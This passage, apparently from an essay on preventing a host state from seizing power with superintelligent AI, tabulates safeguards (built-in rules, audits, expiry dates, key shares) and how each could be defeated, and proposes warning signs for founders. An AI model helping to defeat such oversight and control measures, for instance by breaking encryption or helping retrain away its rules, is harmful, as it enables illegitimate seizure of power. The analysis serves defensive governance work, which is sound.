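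| One layer of the model abroad | The output of that layer | Retrain the layer |
| Rules built into the AI | An AI that agrees to help | Retrain the AI |
| Audits and whistleblowing | Staff, while AI cannot replace them | Dismiss or arrest the critics |
| Expiry dates, exit rights, courts and assemblies | Nothing, unless others can withhold something | Ignore them |

The safeguards near the top of the table are harder to ignore, but a superintelligence could eventually defeat most of them. It might design new chips, find a flaw in the encryption or help the host build its own supply chain. Physical dependence therefore mainly gives the founders time, which they have to use to stop the seizure.

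Promises are most useful while soldiers and engineers still have to decide whether to follow orders, because a clear rule, a court ruling or a published audit can help them see that an order is illegitimate. The founders would also need to know when to refuse a new license or withhold a share of the key. If they waited for proof of a coup, they might act too late, so they could agree on warning signs that are easy to confirm, such as a canceled inspection or an unapproved training run, and let the licenses lapse until the host explained itself.
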